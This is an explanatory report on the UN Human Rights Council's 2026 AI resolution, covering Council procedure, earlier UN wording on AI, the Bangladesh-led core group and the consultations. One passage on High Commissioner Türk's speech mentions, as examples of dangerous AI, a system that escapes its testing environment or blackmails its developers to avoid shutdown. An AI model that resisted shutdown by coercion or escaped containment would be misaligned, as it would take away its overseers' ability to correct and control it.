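# How the UN Human Rights Council negotiated and adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence

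## What did the Council adopt, and how does a draft become a resolution?

On 6 October 2026, at its 63rd session in Geneva, the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted a resolution titled "Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights". No member state asked for a vote. Bangladesh led the eight states that presented the text, according to a press release from its Geneva mission that the news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported in Bengali. The session ran from 7 September to 7 October and produced 37 resolutions. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, a statement for the International Commission of Jurists, describes the AI resolution as the first to focus specifically on AI's effects on human rights. Earlier Council texts had dealt with AI as part of the wider topic of new digital technologies.

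According to a Swiss news agency report, La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), the resolution states that AI must comply with international law at every stage from manufacture to use, and that applications that fail to respect human rights must be banned. States should keep a human in control of decisions involving AI, and developing countries should have a say in how the world regulates the technology. The Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and the UN's human rights office will report in a year.

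That is a journalist's paraphrase, and the resolution itself may not use a word as strong as "banned". Drafts before the Council are numbered in the form A/HRC/63/L.x, and adopted texts in the form A/HRC/RES/63/x. No public account of the adoption found so far gives either number for the AI resolution. Bangladesh had announced the draft under item 3 of the Council's agenda, which covers the promotion and protection of all human rights and includes most thematic texts. Item 4 covers country situations such as Ukraine and Myanmar, and item 10 covers technical assistance.

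### The Council and its powers

The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN member states, created the Council in 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights. CIVICUS's *Key highlights* (2026) identifies the founding text as resolution 60/251. The Assembly elects 47 states to the Council for three-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region.

Every other UN member state is an observer. Observers can speak in debates, negotiate drafts, and write their own drafts and present them to the Council, but they cannot vote or request a vote.

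A Council resolution is not legally binding, so a state that ignores one breaks no law unless a treaty or customary law already imposes the same duty. Resolutions still matter in two ways. Once states have accepted a sentence, it becomes "agreed language", which diplomats copy into later texts because it is hard for states to object to wording they have already let through. A resolution can also record how states understand their existing treaty duties in a new setting, which is much of the purpose of a resolution on AI.

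The Council can also give instructions to the UN itself. It appoints independent experts, opens investigations, orders reports and schedules debates. In 2025, it set up an investigative mechanism for Afghanistan through resolution 60/2. Velez notes that at the 63rd session the Council renewed the monitoring and investigative mandates on Russia, Sudan and Venezuela, each by a vote.

A shortage of money can delay or limit the work those instructions require. Two weeks before the session, Awa Dabo, the Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, briefed states on the finances of her office (OHCHR). Her figures come from an unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. OHCHR's regular budget for 2026 was $221.19 million, about a tenth less than the year before, and the UN had so far released around 80 per cent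 of it. Several reports due at the session would arrive late and unedited. A commission of inquiry on eastern Congo, which the Council had created in February 2025, still could not hire the staff it needed.

### From announcement to tabled draft

A draft resolution usually becomes public at the organisational meeting, which the Council holds about two weeks before each session. The President invites delegations to say what they plan to bring. Other delegations learn the title, agenda item and stated aims of each draft, and can begin asking their capitals for instructions. At the meeting for the 63rd session, on 24 August 2026, Bangladesh announced the AI draft and said its partners were Egypt, Nepal and other states it did not name. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a civil society statement issued after voting had ended, refers to the adopted resolution by the same title that Bangladesh read out.

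The core group, the states that will run the negotiations and present the result, then writes a first draft. A core group can be a single country, and its members do not need seats on the Council. Most drafts build on an earlier resolution. Mexico told the August meeting that its text on migrants would reuse language from a 2024 resolution, and the European Union said it would build its text on Russia from the previous year's. A first resolution on a subject has no earlier version, so its drafters must either borrow agreed language from texts on related subjects or win acceptance for new wording line by line.

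The core group goes through the draft and takes proposals in informal consultations. In August, the President reminded delegations that under resolution 5/1, which sets out the Council's working methods, sponsors should hold at least one such meeting, open to all, before the Council acts on a draft. Observer states take part on the same terms as members. Non-governmental organisations can often contribute too. During the 2023 talks on the Council's digital technologies resolution, GPD, a digital rights organisation, sent written comments and followed the negotiations with other civil society groups (GPD, 2023).

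How much the meetings matter depends on the core group. One open meeting satisfies the President's request, and Rwanda complained in August, saying that consultations should not become a "mere procedural formality". The UN publishes no minutes of the meetings, so outsiders who want to know which state asked for which change must rely on any successive drafts that circulate and on what participants choose to disclose.

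Then the core group formally submits, or "tables", the draft. For the 63rd session, the deadline was 1 p.m. on Thursday 24 September. Only the Council could extend it, in exceptional circumstances and by no more than 24 hours. Sponsors file the draft through an online system, e-deleGATE, and it receives an "L." number. If they later replace the whole text, "Rev.1" is added to the end of the number. The AI draft was adopted 43 days after it was announced and only 12 days after the tabling deadline.

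### Sponsors, amendments and costs

Any UN member state may co-sponsor a draft, with or without a seat on the Council. A co-sponsor lends its name to the draft but need not have helped write it. States can keep signing up in e-deleGATE after tabling, and core groups seek them out because a doubtful government can see from a long, regionally mixed list that few others would join it in opposing the draft. However, a state can withdraw its co-sponsorship at any time before the Council acts.

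A state that has failed to change a paragraph in the consultations can propose an amendment, whether it is a member of the Council or an observer. Each amendment gets its own "L." number, and the Council votes on it before considering the draft as a whole, unless the draft's sponsors accept it or the state that proposed it withdraws it. Drafts on contested subjects attract several amendments. The UN Human Rights Council's (2026) running order for 7 July 2026 listed four to a single draft on child, early and forced marriage. Its list for the previous day (2026) shows one of the amendments to a draft on women and care work as withdrawn.

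Sponsors can also make late changes through an oral revision, in which they read out new wording in the chamber before the Council acts, often to avert an amendment or a threatened vote. The speaker lists for the March 2026 session, the United Nations' *61st regular session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), describe Denmark's draft renewing the mandate of the UN's expert on torture as adopted "without a vote as orally revised". After an oral revision, the adopted text differs from the tabled draft. The difference usually marks a concession, so comparing the two texts helps in reconstructing a negotiation.

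Before the Council acts, the secretariat also estimates what the draft would cost, a figure UN documents call the "programme budget implications", or PBI. It covers whatever the draft would have the UN do, such as paying staff to write a report or run a meeting. In a year of budget cuts, states can use the cost to argue against a draft even when nobody opposes its substance. When Indonesia announced a new resolution on child nutrition in August, it promised to request nothing that would cost money.

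### In the chamber

The UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025) shows the last steps in order for one draft in July 2025. Uruguay, an observer, introduced the draft, which extended the mandate of the independent expert on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Brazil, a member and fellow sponsor, spoke briefly. The President announced that eight more states had joined the sponsors and that the draft would cost $2,155,800. Members then made general statements, all in favour.

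Explanations of vote came next. UN rules bar a state from explaining its vote on its own proposal, so Belgium, Cyprus, Iceland and the Netherlands first withdrew their sponsorship in order to speak. All four still voted yes. Kuwait, speaking for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, said that "key differences remained" and requested a vote. The draft passed by 29 to 15, with 3 abstentions.

Kuwait could do this because it held a seat. Any of the 47 members can force a vote without a seconder and without giving a reason, but an observer that objects has to find a member willing to ask for one. If nobody asks, the President declares the draft adopted. The Council adopted its latest resolution on digital technologies at the same July meeting, and the catalogue entry for the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025) lists it as "Adopted without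 vote".

### What adoption without a vote means

Diplomats also call this adoption by consensus, but it requires only that no member asks for a vote, not that every member supports the text. The official result is the same whether a government keeps quiet because it likes the text, expects to lose a vote, has won enough changes to accept the rest, or prefers to save its opposition for another resolution.

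States with reservations can put them on record in two ways. In an explanation of position, a state says how it reads the text or what it objects to. For example, it may say that it understands a paragraph to create no new obligations. These statements usually appear on UN speaker lists under "explanation of vote", even when no vote took place. A state can go further and dissociate itself, declaring that it does not join the consensus on the resolution or on particular paragraphs. Dissociation does not change the text or the result, but if someone later cites the paragraph as agreed language, the state can answer that it never agreed to it.

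States sometimes make these statements only after the Council has moved on to other drafts. On the final day of the March 2026 session, India gave an explanation just before the Council adopted a resolution on sustainable development without a vote (United Nations, 2026). Switzerland, Spain, Egypt, Indonesia and Kuwait waited to explain their positions until the Council had finished with every draft under item 3. Anyone looking for objections to a single item 3 resolution therefore has to check the record through to the end of the agenda item.

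Adopting a resolution without a vote does not prove that every Council member supports it, as the 2023 resolution on Afghanistan illustrates. A year earlier, a resolution on the same country had passed by 29 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, so more than a third of the members had declined to support it. In October 2023 Spain presented the new draft on behalf of the European Union, and the Council adopted it without a vote. The Geneva Centre's *HRC54 Adoption of Resolutions* (2023) records that China and Pakistan both took the floor beforehand to explain their positions. It does not give their arguments, but the previous year's vote suggests that some members probably still had doubts.

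## What had the UN already agreed about AI and human rights?

The states that negotiated the AI resolution in 2026 could copy a lot of wording from earlier UN texts. The Council had adopted a resolution on digital technologies every two years since 2019, and the 2023 resolution set out in some detail how human rights apply to AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution devoted entirely to AI. *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (Munoz Tellez, 2024), a commentary for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, describes it as the Assembly's first on the subject.

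Velez's description of the October 2026 text as the Council's first holds only if it means a resolution solely about AI. No earlier Council resolution of that kind has come to light. *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the digital technologies series, which South Korea leads, as the Council's first to cover the overall human rights implications of new technologies, including AI. Both claims can be true, because South Korea's is about a whole group of technologies. But the 2023 resolution also focused on AI, so the 2026 text had a closer precedent than the word "first" suggests.

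### From digital technologies to AI

The series began in July 2019 with resolution 41/11, in which the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a panel of experts, to report on the effects of new technologies on human rights. In the second resolution, 47/23, the UN Human Rights Council (2021) stressed the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" in the use of digital technologies. A vote was requested, and the Council adopted the text by 44 votes to none, with 3 abstentions.

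In 2023 the core group (Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea) turned the series towards AI, according to Global Partners Digital's assessment of the resulting resolution, *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023). That resolution, 53/29, kept the old title, and large parts of it deal with other matters, such as technical standards and unequal access to the internet. AI is the subject of two long preamble paragraphs and the longest numbered paragraph.

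A UN resolution opens with a preamble, which gives background and reasons. States usually care more about the numbered "operative" paragraphs that follow, which contain the resolution's calls, requests and decisions. In the preamble of resolution 53/29, the UN Human Rights Council recognised that AI can help people enjoy their rights, for example by improving access to health care and education. It also listed uses that carry "serious risks" without safeguards, including facial recognition, profiling, tracking, behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals. The Council ended the passage by stressing that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but it did not identify those applications there or ask anyone to stop using them.

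Paragraph 3 is the operative part on AI. The Council highlighted the need to respect, protect and promote human rights "throughout the lifecycle" of AI systems. The life cycle runs from the first design decisions to the system's last use, so a state cannot wait until a system harms somebody before it considers their rights. Under this heading the paragraph lists six things that need "particular attention":

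- protection from harm, through impact assessments, human oversight, remedies and legal responsibility
- protection from discrimination, which includes checking training data for bias
- transparency, and "adequate explainability" of decisions that AI supports
- the handling of data in line with human rights law
- stronger oversight and enforcement bodies, "as necessary"
- research on preventing the spread of disinformation and hate speech, including where AI moderates online content

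The content is specific, but the wording is weak, highlighting the importance of a need to pay attention rather than calling on states to act.

GPD welcomed the paragraph but regretted what the Council had left out. Together with other groups, including the free expression organisation Article 19, it had asked for a recommendation to halt or ban AI systems whose uses are incompatible with human rights law. OHCHR had recommended this in a 2021 report on privacy. According to GPD, the "unacceptable risk" sentence was a weakened compromise. GPD had also wanted the Council to state explicitly that safeguards must be in place before anyone releases a system, but the Council did not do so.

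The Council gave OHCHR three jobs in resolution 53/29. The first was a report mapping what UN human rights bodies had already said about digital technologies, including AI. OHCHR's Scott Campbell introduced it to states in July 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). The second was a report, due in 2025, on how technology companies apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, which the Council endorsed in 2011, companies should identify and prevent harm they may do to people's rights, and help to put right any that occurs. The third was to expand OHCHR's capacity to work on digital technologies and advise governments that ask.

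The sponsors were still changing the text on the day of adoption. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Five Resolutions*, a meeting summary, lists the draft as adopted without a vote "as orally revised" but does not give the revisions. GPD's assessment lists a publicly accessible digital resource among OHCHR's tasks, but the adopted resolution does not include it. The sponsors may have dropped it at the last moment, perhaps to save money, but that is a guess from comparing the two documents.

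### Who objected in 2023

India joined the consensus but dissociated itself from paragraph 3. Its delegate, Seema Pujani, explained why in *General Comments by India on consideration of the Resolution* (Permanent Mission of India, 2023). She said the paragraph "employs non-consensual language" but did not specify which words. India also feared that greatly expanding OHCHR's capacity in this one field could interfere with the office's other work, and was disappointed that the core group had not fully accepted its request for an "incremental approach".

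India also complained that the text was unbalanced because it repeatedly mentioned the Guiding Principles and companies' responsibilities, but never the UN working group on business and human rights. India objected, too, that the text left out the AI standards work of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency it wanted to lead on those standards.

China went further and dissociated itself from the entire resolution, but did not ask for a vote, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Anyone who later copied the Council's main paragraph on AI could still call it agreed language, but two states with about a third of the world's people between them had put on record that they did not accept it.

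### The General Assembly and unlawful uses of AI

On 19 December 2023, five months after GPD failed to get the limit in Geneva, the UN General Assembly adopted one in New York, though in a milder form than a ban. Paragraph 20 of its resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), called on governments, and on companies and others where relevant, to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI applications if they are "impossible to operate" without breaking human rights law, or if they create "undue risks" to people's rights.

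This formula is the closest thing to a prohibition that the 2026 negotiators inherited. "Impossible" covers only systems that cannot be run lawfully. If police misuse a facial recognition system that they could have run lawfully, they have broken the law, but the system does not meet the test. "Undue risks" is looser and could cover many more systems, but the Assembly did not say who decides when a risk is undue, and it gave no list of examples.

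The call to stop in the 2023 version applies "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place, which makes it more like a moratorium than a ban. This condition makes little sense for applications that nobody can ever operate lawfully, since no safeguard would make them lawful. In practice, it affects applications that are too risky for now.

Resolution 78/213 is also the strongest of these texts on surveillance. The Assembly urged states not to use "unlawful or arbitrary surveillance techniques", including hacking, and not to interfere with encryption. It asked them to use targeted surveillance tools only where this is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and where people whose rights are violated have a remedy. These provisions are not specific to AI, but they plainly cover AI tools used for surveillance. The Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 80/215, by a vote at its eightieth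 session.

On 21 March 2024, three months after resolution 78/213, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It was adopted without a vote. The draft had 55 sponsors when it was tabled, including the United States, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. Bangladesh, Egypt and Nepal, the three countries named when the 2026 draft was announced, were not among them.

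Paragraph 5 of the development resolution repeats the call to "refrain from or cease", but refers to AI "systems" instead of "applications" and singles out risks to people in vulnerable situations. It also leaves out the "unless and until" clause, which makes its wording stricter than that of the human rights resolution. It was also the more useful version to copy, because the whole Assembly had adopted it without a vote.

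In exchange, the preamble restricts the term "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, for the purposes of the resolution, to systems "in the non-military domain". The natural reading is that the Assembly meant to exclude weapons and other military AI altogether. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because paragraph 5 refers only to "artificial intelligence systems", without the three adjectives used in the defined term. Neither 53/29 nor 78/213 contains such an exclusion. Drafters in 2026 therefore had precedents both for excluding military AI and for not mentioning it.

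The same sentence of the preamble gives the fullest definition of the life cycle in any of these texts. It lists eleven stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", including sale and procurement. It therefore covers both a company that sells a system and a ministry that buys one, even if neither runs the system.

In resolution 78/265, the General Assembly encouraged states to promote human oversight "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. It gave human review of automated decisions and human alternatives to them as examples, but did not say that a human must make the final decision.

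Most of the resolution is about development. The Assembly resolved to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", and asked states to help poorer countries with training, infrastructure, funding and technology. Any technology transfer is to be "on mutually agreed terms", meaning that the owner must consent. That phrase has been contentious. The UN Human Rights Council record shows that in July 2025, when the Council discussed a draft on access to medicines that went to a vote, the European Union insisted that transfers be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, and Colombia called a purely voluntary approach unacceptable.

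Munoz Tellez wrote that the resolution presents AI development in a positive light and recognises some of the risks, "though not sufficiently".

### The Council's 2025 resolution

The same six states led the next resolution in the digital technologies series, 59/11, in July 2025. The UN Human Rights Council catalogue lists 40 sponsors at tabling, and 21 more joined before the Council acted. South Korea's representative told the Council that work on the subject suffered from overlaps, contradictions and poor coordination, and that the draft was meant to "break down silos". He hoped for consensus "like previous resolutions on the same subject", but did not mention that the Council had held a vote in 2021.

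The Council asked for regular meetings of the UN bodies that work on digital technologies and for a meeting open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. It also asked for a study to clarify what states must do, and what companies are responsible for, across the life cycle of these technologies. The estimated cost was $107,200. Germany praised the sponsors for keeping it as low as they could.

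The main change on AI was that the Council's own series of resolutions now included the Assembly's wording, from 78/213, on refraining from AI applications that are impossible to operate lawfully. Two years earlier the Council had adopted only the sentence on "unacceptable risk". Czechia thanked the sponsors for including the Assembly's wording. It also welcomed the "human rights-based approach" being mentioned "at least in the preamble", but had presumably wanted the phrase in an operative paragraph.

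China was the only state to record objections before the adoption. It said the paragraph on the open meeting did not properly reflect the Council's rules on which non-governmental organisations may take part, and that the text should not contain language that lacked consensus. China still joined the consensus, which it had not done in 2023. Its delegate said it did so because the subject was important, and thanked the sponsors for consulting widely.

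The Council had found it harder to agree on a Norwegian-led resolution on human rights defenders and new technologies, which it adopted in April 2025. More than 50 countries co-sponsored it, according to Baltazar and Martins (2025) of the Association for Progressive Communications. ISHR's *States adopt substantive resolution on human rights defenders* reports that it took 12 informal sessions to agree on a text, and that some states then proposed amendments to weaken it. The Council also adopted this resolution without a vote.

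### OHCHR's June 2026 report

OHCHR published the study on 18 June 2026, nine weeks before Bangladesh announced its draft. It focuses on states, whose duties on AI had received too little attention, according to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

Its central idea is due diligence, which the UN had until then discussed mainly as something companies do. OHCHR applies it to governments, which should assess an AI system's effects on human rights before and while they use it, in consultation with the people affected. One assessment at the start is not enough, because some harm builds up slowly or falls on a whole group. For example, a welfare system might treat each applicant only slightly unfairly but still put a minority at a serious disadvantage, which officials who check single cases would probably miss.

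Several of the recommendations go beyond anything states had agreed to. OHCHR wants governments to refrain from or prohibit the use of AI in high-risk settings where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. It names law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and the military, although resolution 78/265 leaves out military uses. A government would have to show that it can control the risks, whereas the Assembly's formula requires a critic to show that lawful use is impossible.

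OHCHR also recommends independent assessments when governments buy AI from companies, a right to contest decisions made with the help of AI, and an end to trade-secret claims so broad that they keep people from getting justice. The report is advice from UN officials, and no state has to accept its wording, so delegations could cite it in the negotiations but couldn't call it agreed language.

### Two Council resolutions in July 2026

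On 6 July 2026, seven weeks before the AI draft was announced, the Council adopted two more texts with substantial passages on AI, both without a vote.

One draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026), had 40 sponsors, 34 of them European and none African or South Asian. It is a good example of how states reuse agreed language. Paragraph 11 copies the "refrain from or cease" paragraph of General Assembly resolution 78/265 almost word for word, but omits the mention of people in vulnerable situations. The sponsors also took a paragraph on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content from 78/265, including the qualification "where technically feasible and appropriate". They did not copy the definition that limits 78/265 to non-military AI.

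The other resolution, on freedom of opinion and expression, came from Canada and a core group, according to *Freedom of Opinion and Expression*, the European Union's statement on the draft. Under the resolution, as Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026) summarises it, nobody should develop or use AI applications that cannot operate in line with human rights law. If that paraphrase is accurate, the Council went further than the Assembly, whose wording, "refrain from or cease the use of", does not cover development. The Council also called for stronger safeguards on surveillance and biometric identification, and urged AI developers to carry out human rights due diligence.

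In each resolution, the Council ordered a study from OHCHR for its 67th session, one on AI and disinformation and the other on threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI. When Bangladesh's group began its talks, OHCHR had just finished one report on AI and still had to write these two studies with a shrinking budget.

### The wording available in 2026

| Subject | Formula | Where it appears |
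|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | Respect, protect and promote human rights "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems | 53/29, para. 3; 78/213, para. 19; 78/265, para. 5 |
| Unlawful uses | "Refrain from or cease the use of" AI that is "impossible to operate" lawfully or poses "undue risks" | 78/213, para. 20 (with "unless and until"); 78/265, para. 5; disinformation resolution (2026), para. 11; in part, 59/11 |
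| Human oversight | "Human oversight, accountability and legal responsibility" | 53/29, para. 3; 78/213, para. 20; a softer version in 78/265, para. 6 |
| Surveillance | No "unlawful or arbitrary surveillance techniques"; targeted tools only if lawful, necessary and proportionate | 78/213, paras. 15 and 16 |
| Business responsibility | Companies' "responsibility to respect human rights" under the Guiding Principles | 53/29, preamble; 78/213, para. 4 |
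| Digital divides | "Close all digital divides"; "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides" | 53/29, preamble, and 78/213, para. 8; 78/265, para. 1 |

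## Who drafted the resolution, and how did the talks run?

Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal drafted the AI resolution and presented it to the Council. Bangladesh's Geneva mission listed the eight states in a press release, reported by bdnews24.com, and credited Bangladesh with starting the initiative.

Only Egypt and Kuwait in the core group held Council seats in 2026. Bangladesh and Algeria had been members until the end of 2025, so Bangladesh announced its draft almost eight months after its term ended. This made little difference because nobody called a vote. But if another state had put a hostile amendment to the vote, the core group would have had only two votes of its own to defend the text.

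| State | UN regional group | Council seat in 2026 | First named as a member of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Asia-Pacific | No (until end of 2025) | Announcement, 24 August |
| Egypt | Africa | Yes | Announcement, 24 August |
| Nepal | Asia-Pacific | No | Announcement, 24 August |
| Algeria | Africa | No (until end of 2025) | Consultations, 16–18 September |
| Austria | Western Europe and others | No | Consultations, 16–18 September |
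| Kuwait | Asia-Pacific | Yes | Consultations, 16–18 September |
| Greece | Western Europe and others | No | Press release, 6 October |
| Guyana | Latin America and Caribbean | No | Press release, 6 October |

Velez describes the resolution as led by Bangladesh and other states "from the Global South", a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. That fits six of the eight states, counting Kuwait, which is rich but belongs to the developing countries' bloc at the UN. The other two, Austria and Greece, are members of the European Union.

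States in Geneva often negotiate in blocs, and EU governments usually coordinate their positions. Five of the eight sponsors (Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Guyana and Kuwait) belong to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), the bloc that forced the July 2025 vote on sexual orientation and gender identity. With both European and OIC members, the core group could hear objections from either side early and carry compromises back. This is an inference from the list of members, as nobody in the group has publicly explained how it came together.

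The group also seems to have grown. In August, Bangladesh named Egypt and Nepal and referred to "other members" without naming them. Six missions, not including Greece or Guyana, then organised the September consultations. Those two may have joined during or after the talks, which would suggest that the draft was gaining support, or they may have belonged from the start and let others organise the meetings.

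### Why Bangladesh took the lead

Bangladesh gave its reasons at the organisational meeting on 24 August, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate said the group approached AI "first and foremost" as something that could help people enjoy their rights and help countries develop. The delegate then turned to the risks, particularly where AI makes or supports decisions about individuals.

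The group wanted the Council to consider how established human rights principles could "remain meaningful and effective" as the technology spread. It proposed applying existing law to AI rather than creating new rights. Egypt, which spoke a few minutes later, made the same point, saying that AI should stay consistent with "existing international human rights law". This would have reassured governments worried about taking on new obligations.

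Bangladesh also wanted international cooperation, capacity building and "meaningful participation" to be integral to the discussion. Capacity building is the UN's term for helping countries with training, expertise and institutions. This part of the statement most clearly reflects the interests of a developing country, which is likely to use AI systems built elsewhere under rules it had little say in writing.

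The delegate used much of the rest of the statement to give reassurances that the initiative would not duplicate existing work or create "parallel mechanisms", and that the group wanted a text the Council could adopt by consensus. Earlier that afternoon, Dabo had told delegations that efforts to "streamline, downsize, merge, or conclude mandates" remained critical. Australia announced that its resolution on national human rights institutions would come up only every three years. A new resolution on a new subject ran against that trend, so Bangladesh needed to justify it. Indonesia promised that its draft on child nutrition would cost nothing, but Bangladesh made no such promise about its own.

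Irene Khan, Bangladesh's ambassador to the UN in New York, made a similar argument on 28 September, four days after the deadline for tabling drafts. She spoke at an event for the 25th anniversary of the Durban Declaration, a UN declaration against racism. According to The Bangladesh Today's *Human rights, equality must be ensured in AI development* (2026), Khan called for equality and non-discrimination in AI development, and wanted new technologies to serve sustainable development instead of fuelling hatred and violence.

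None of these statements explains why Bangladesh acted rather than another country that could have made the same case. Experience may be part of the reason, because in June 2026 Bangladesh, the Philippines and Viet Nam had organised the consultations on the Council's climate change resolution. Climate change is another subject on which developing countries want help with a problem largely created elsewhere. The initiative also had backing in Dhaka. Bangladesh's mission in Geneva said it had presented the draft in August under the foreign ministry's guidance.

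### Four meetings in three days

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | Bangladesh and Egypt announce the draft |
| Before 16 September | First draft goes to other delegations (presumed; exact date unknown) |
| 16 September, 3–6 p.m. | First informal consultation |
| 17 September, 9–10.30 a.m. | Second consultation |
| 18 September, 9–10.30 a.m. | Third consultation |
| 18 September, 4.30–6 p.m. | Fourth consultation |
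| 24 September, 1 p.m. | Deadline for tabling |
| 6 October | The Council adopts the resolution |

According to the press release, Bangladesh presented "the resolution" in August, but the delegate presented only a title and a set of aims at the meeting. No draft has come to light, so it is impossible to say what changed between meetings. The date the group tabled the text is also unknown.

The core group scheduled four consultations totaling seven and a half hours. The first began more than three weeks after the announcement, and the last ended 51 hours after the first began. Unless the group had circulated its draft well in advance, a diplomat who heard a new proposal on Wednesday afternoon had until Friday evening to get instructions from the capital.

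The sponsors of the session's texts on child nutrition, landmines and Indigenous Peoples each scheduled six meetings, compared with four for the AI draft, and were still holding them on 21 or 22 September. The resolution on human rights defenders and new technologies took 12 informal sessions in 2025. The smaller number for the AI draft could mean that it relied on wording states had already accepted, or that the main bargaining took place elsewhere. The group had almost six days between its last scheduled meeting and the tabling deadline, enough time to revise the text, talk privately to the delegations that still had problems with it, or add a meeting at short notice.

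The consultations were open to other states, but there is no public list of those that attended. Attending was difficult for small missions. On Friday 18 September, the last AI meeting overlapped with a three-hour consultation on China's accessibility draft, which also dealt with AI, so a delegation with one technology specialist had to choose between them. Algeria was also a listed organiser of both the AI talks and the landmine talks, which were scheduled for the same time that morning and again that afternoon. In August, the President had asked sponsors to consider the constraints on smaller delegations when planning meetings.

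Non-governmental organisations without staff in Geneva probably could not follow the talks at all. The announcements for the AI talks listed only a room, whereas the European Union offered a hybrid format for its September talks on Russia. Before the Council's March session, ISHR complained that very few informal consultations were accessible online, because the states that organise them must pay for the connection, and that this kept out groups from the Global South in particular.

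Some civil society organisations nevertheless knew the resolution well enough to comment on it in detail the day after the Council adopted it. In a joint statement published by ISHR, they asked the core group to examine AI's environmental harms more closely in future, so they evidently expect the group to continue its work.

The number of states that co-sponsored the resolution is also unknown. The Council's 2025 resolution on digital technologies had 61 sponsors by the time it was adopted. Without a comparable figure for the AI resolution, nobody can tell whether Bangladesh's group attracted more support than the older series, or support from different regions.

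### Türk's call for red lines

When the session opened on 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used part of his opening speech to give a much more alarming account of AI than Bangladesh had given in August. He shared the concern of people inside the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". In his view, a system that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is too powerful.

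Türk wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety "before it is too late". At a minimum, he said, the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) describes these as things the technology should never be permitted to do. He also called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He said he would write to AI companies to urge them to reduce the risks within their control.

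He blamed the delay on a concentration of power. Everyone acknowledged the need for rules, he said, "but where is the action?" He said delay benefited the large technology companies, and that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI. He did see some progress, including two new UN initiatives, the Global Dialogue on AI and an independent scientific panel. He welcomed South Korea's AI governance measures.

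In the part of the speech about wars, Türk said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. Ukraine had reportedly also tested such weapons in the field. He joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. This went further than his office's June report, whose advice on military AI applied only where governments could not control the risks.

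The speech did not mention Bangladesh's draft, and the two had different aims. Türk was asking for an agreement among the fairly small number of states with power over the companies that build the most advanced systems, or over their suppliers. The eight states in the core group, none of which is home to a leading AI developer, were writing a text for every government, including those that will only ever buy AI. The Council also had no power to enforce red lines or inspect models. The speech was more useful to delegations that wanted firmer limits, because they could cite it to show that the UN's top human rights official considered the danger urgent. There is no public record of whether any of them did so.

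### Did other drafts compete with this one?

Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), a report on the opening day, said countries were bringing "competing proposals" on AI to the Council. Arete News tagged the story with Bangladesh, Egypt, Nepal, Armenia and South Korea, which suggests the phrase referred to three initiatives: the AI draft, an Armenian draft on women and girls, and the work of the South Korean group behind the digital technologies resolutions.

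Armenia's draft dealt with international cooperation to protect the rights of women and girls "in the context of digital technologies". It covered online discrimination and women's part in deciding how technologies are designed and governed. This overlapped with Bangladesh's call for meaningful participation, though Bangladesh was mainly concerned with the influence of poorer countries. Armenia scheduled three consultations, one on the morning of the day the AI talks began.

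China had more invested in the subject. It ran the talks on a resolution on accessibility with Cameroon, Pakistan and Türkiye. The Council adopted that resolution by consensus on 5 October, the day before it adopted the AI text. According to Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026), China proposed it on behalf of 47 countries, up from the 30 it had cited for the first version in 2024. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, said that the resolution covered the opportunities and challenges of AI and called on countries to prioritise innovation, openness, fairness and safety in digital technologies, in order to make information and communications more accessible.

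On 16 September, the day of the first consultation on Bangladesh's draft, China held a side event on how AI can advance human rights. Xinhua's *China hosts event themed "AI empowering human rights development" in Geneva* (2026) reports that nearly 100 people from more than 20 countries attended. Speakers described brain-computer interfaces for disabled people in Beijing and AI tools that help people who stutter. One Chinese speaker called AI a double-edged sword, but the examples were of beneficial uses.

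China's resolution did not obstruct Bangladesh's. China's text concerned one benefit of the technology, and Egypt, a member of the AI core group, spoke in support of it. Both resolutions also addressed help for developing countries. China may have found it easier to accept a general resolution on AI that, like Bangladesh's statement, began with the technology's potential.

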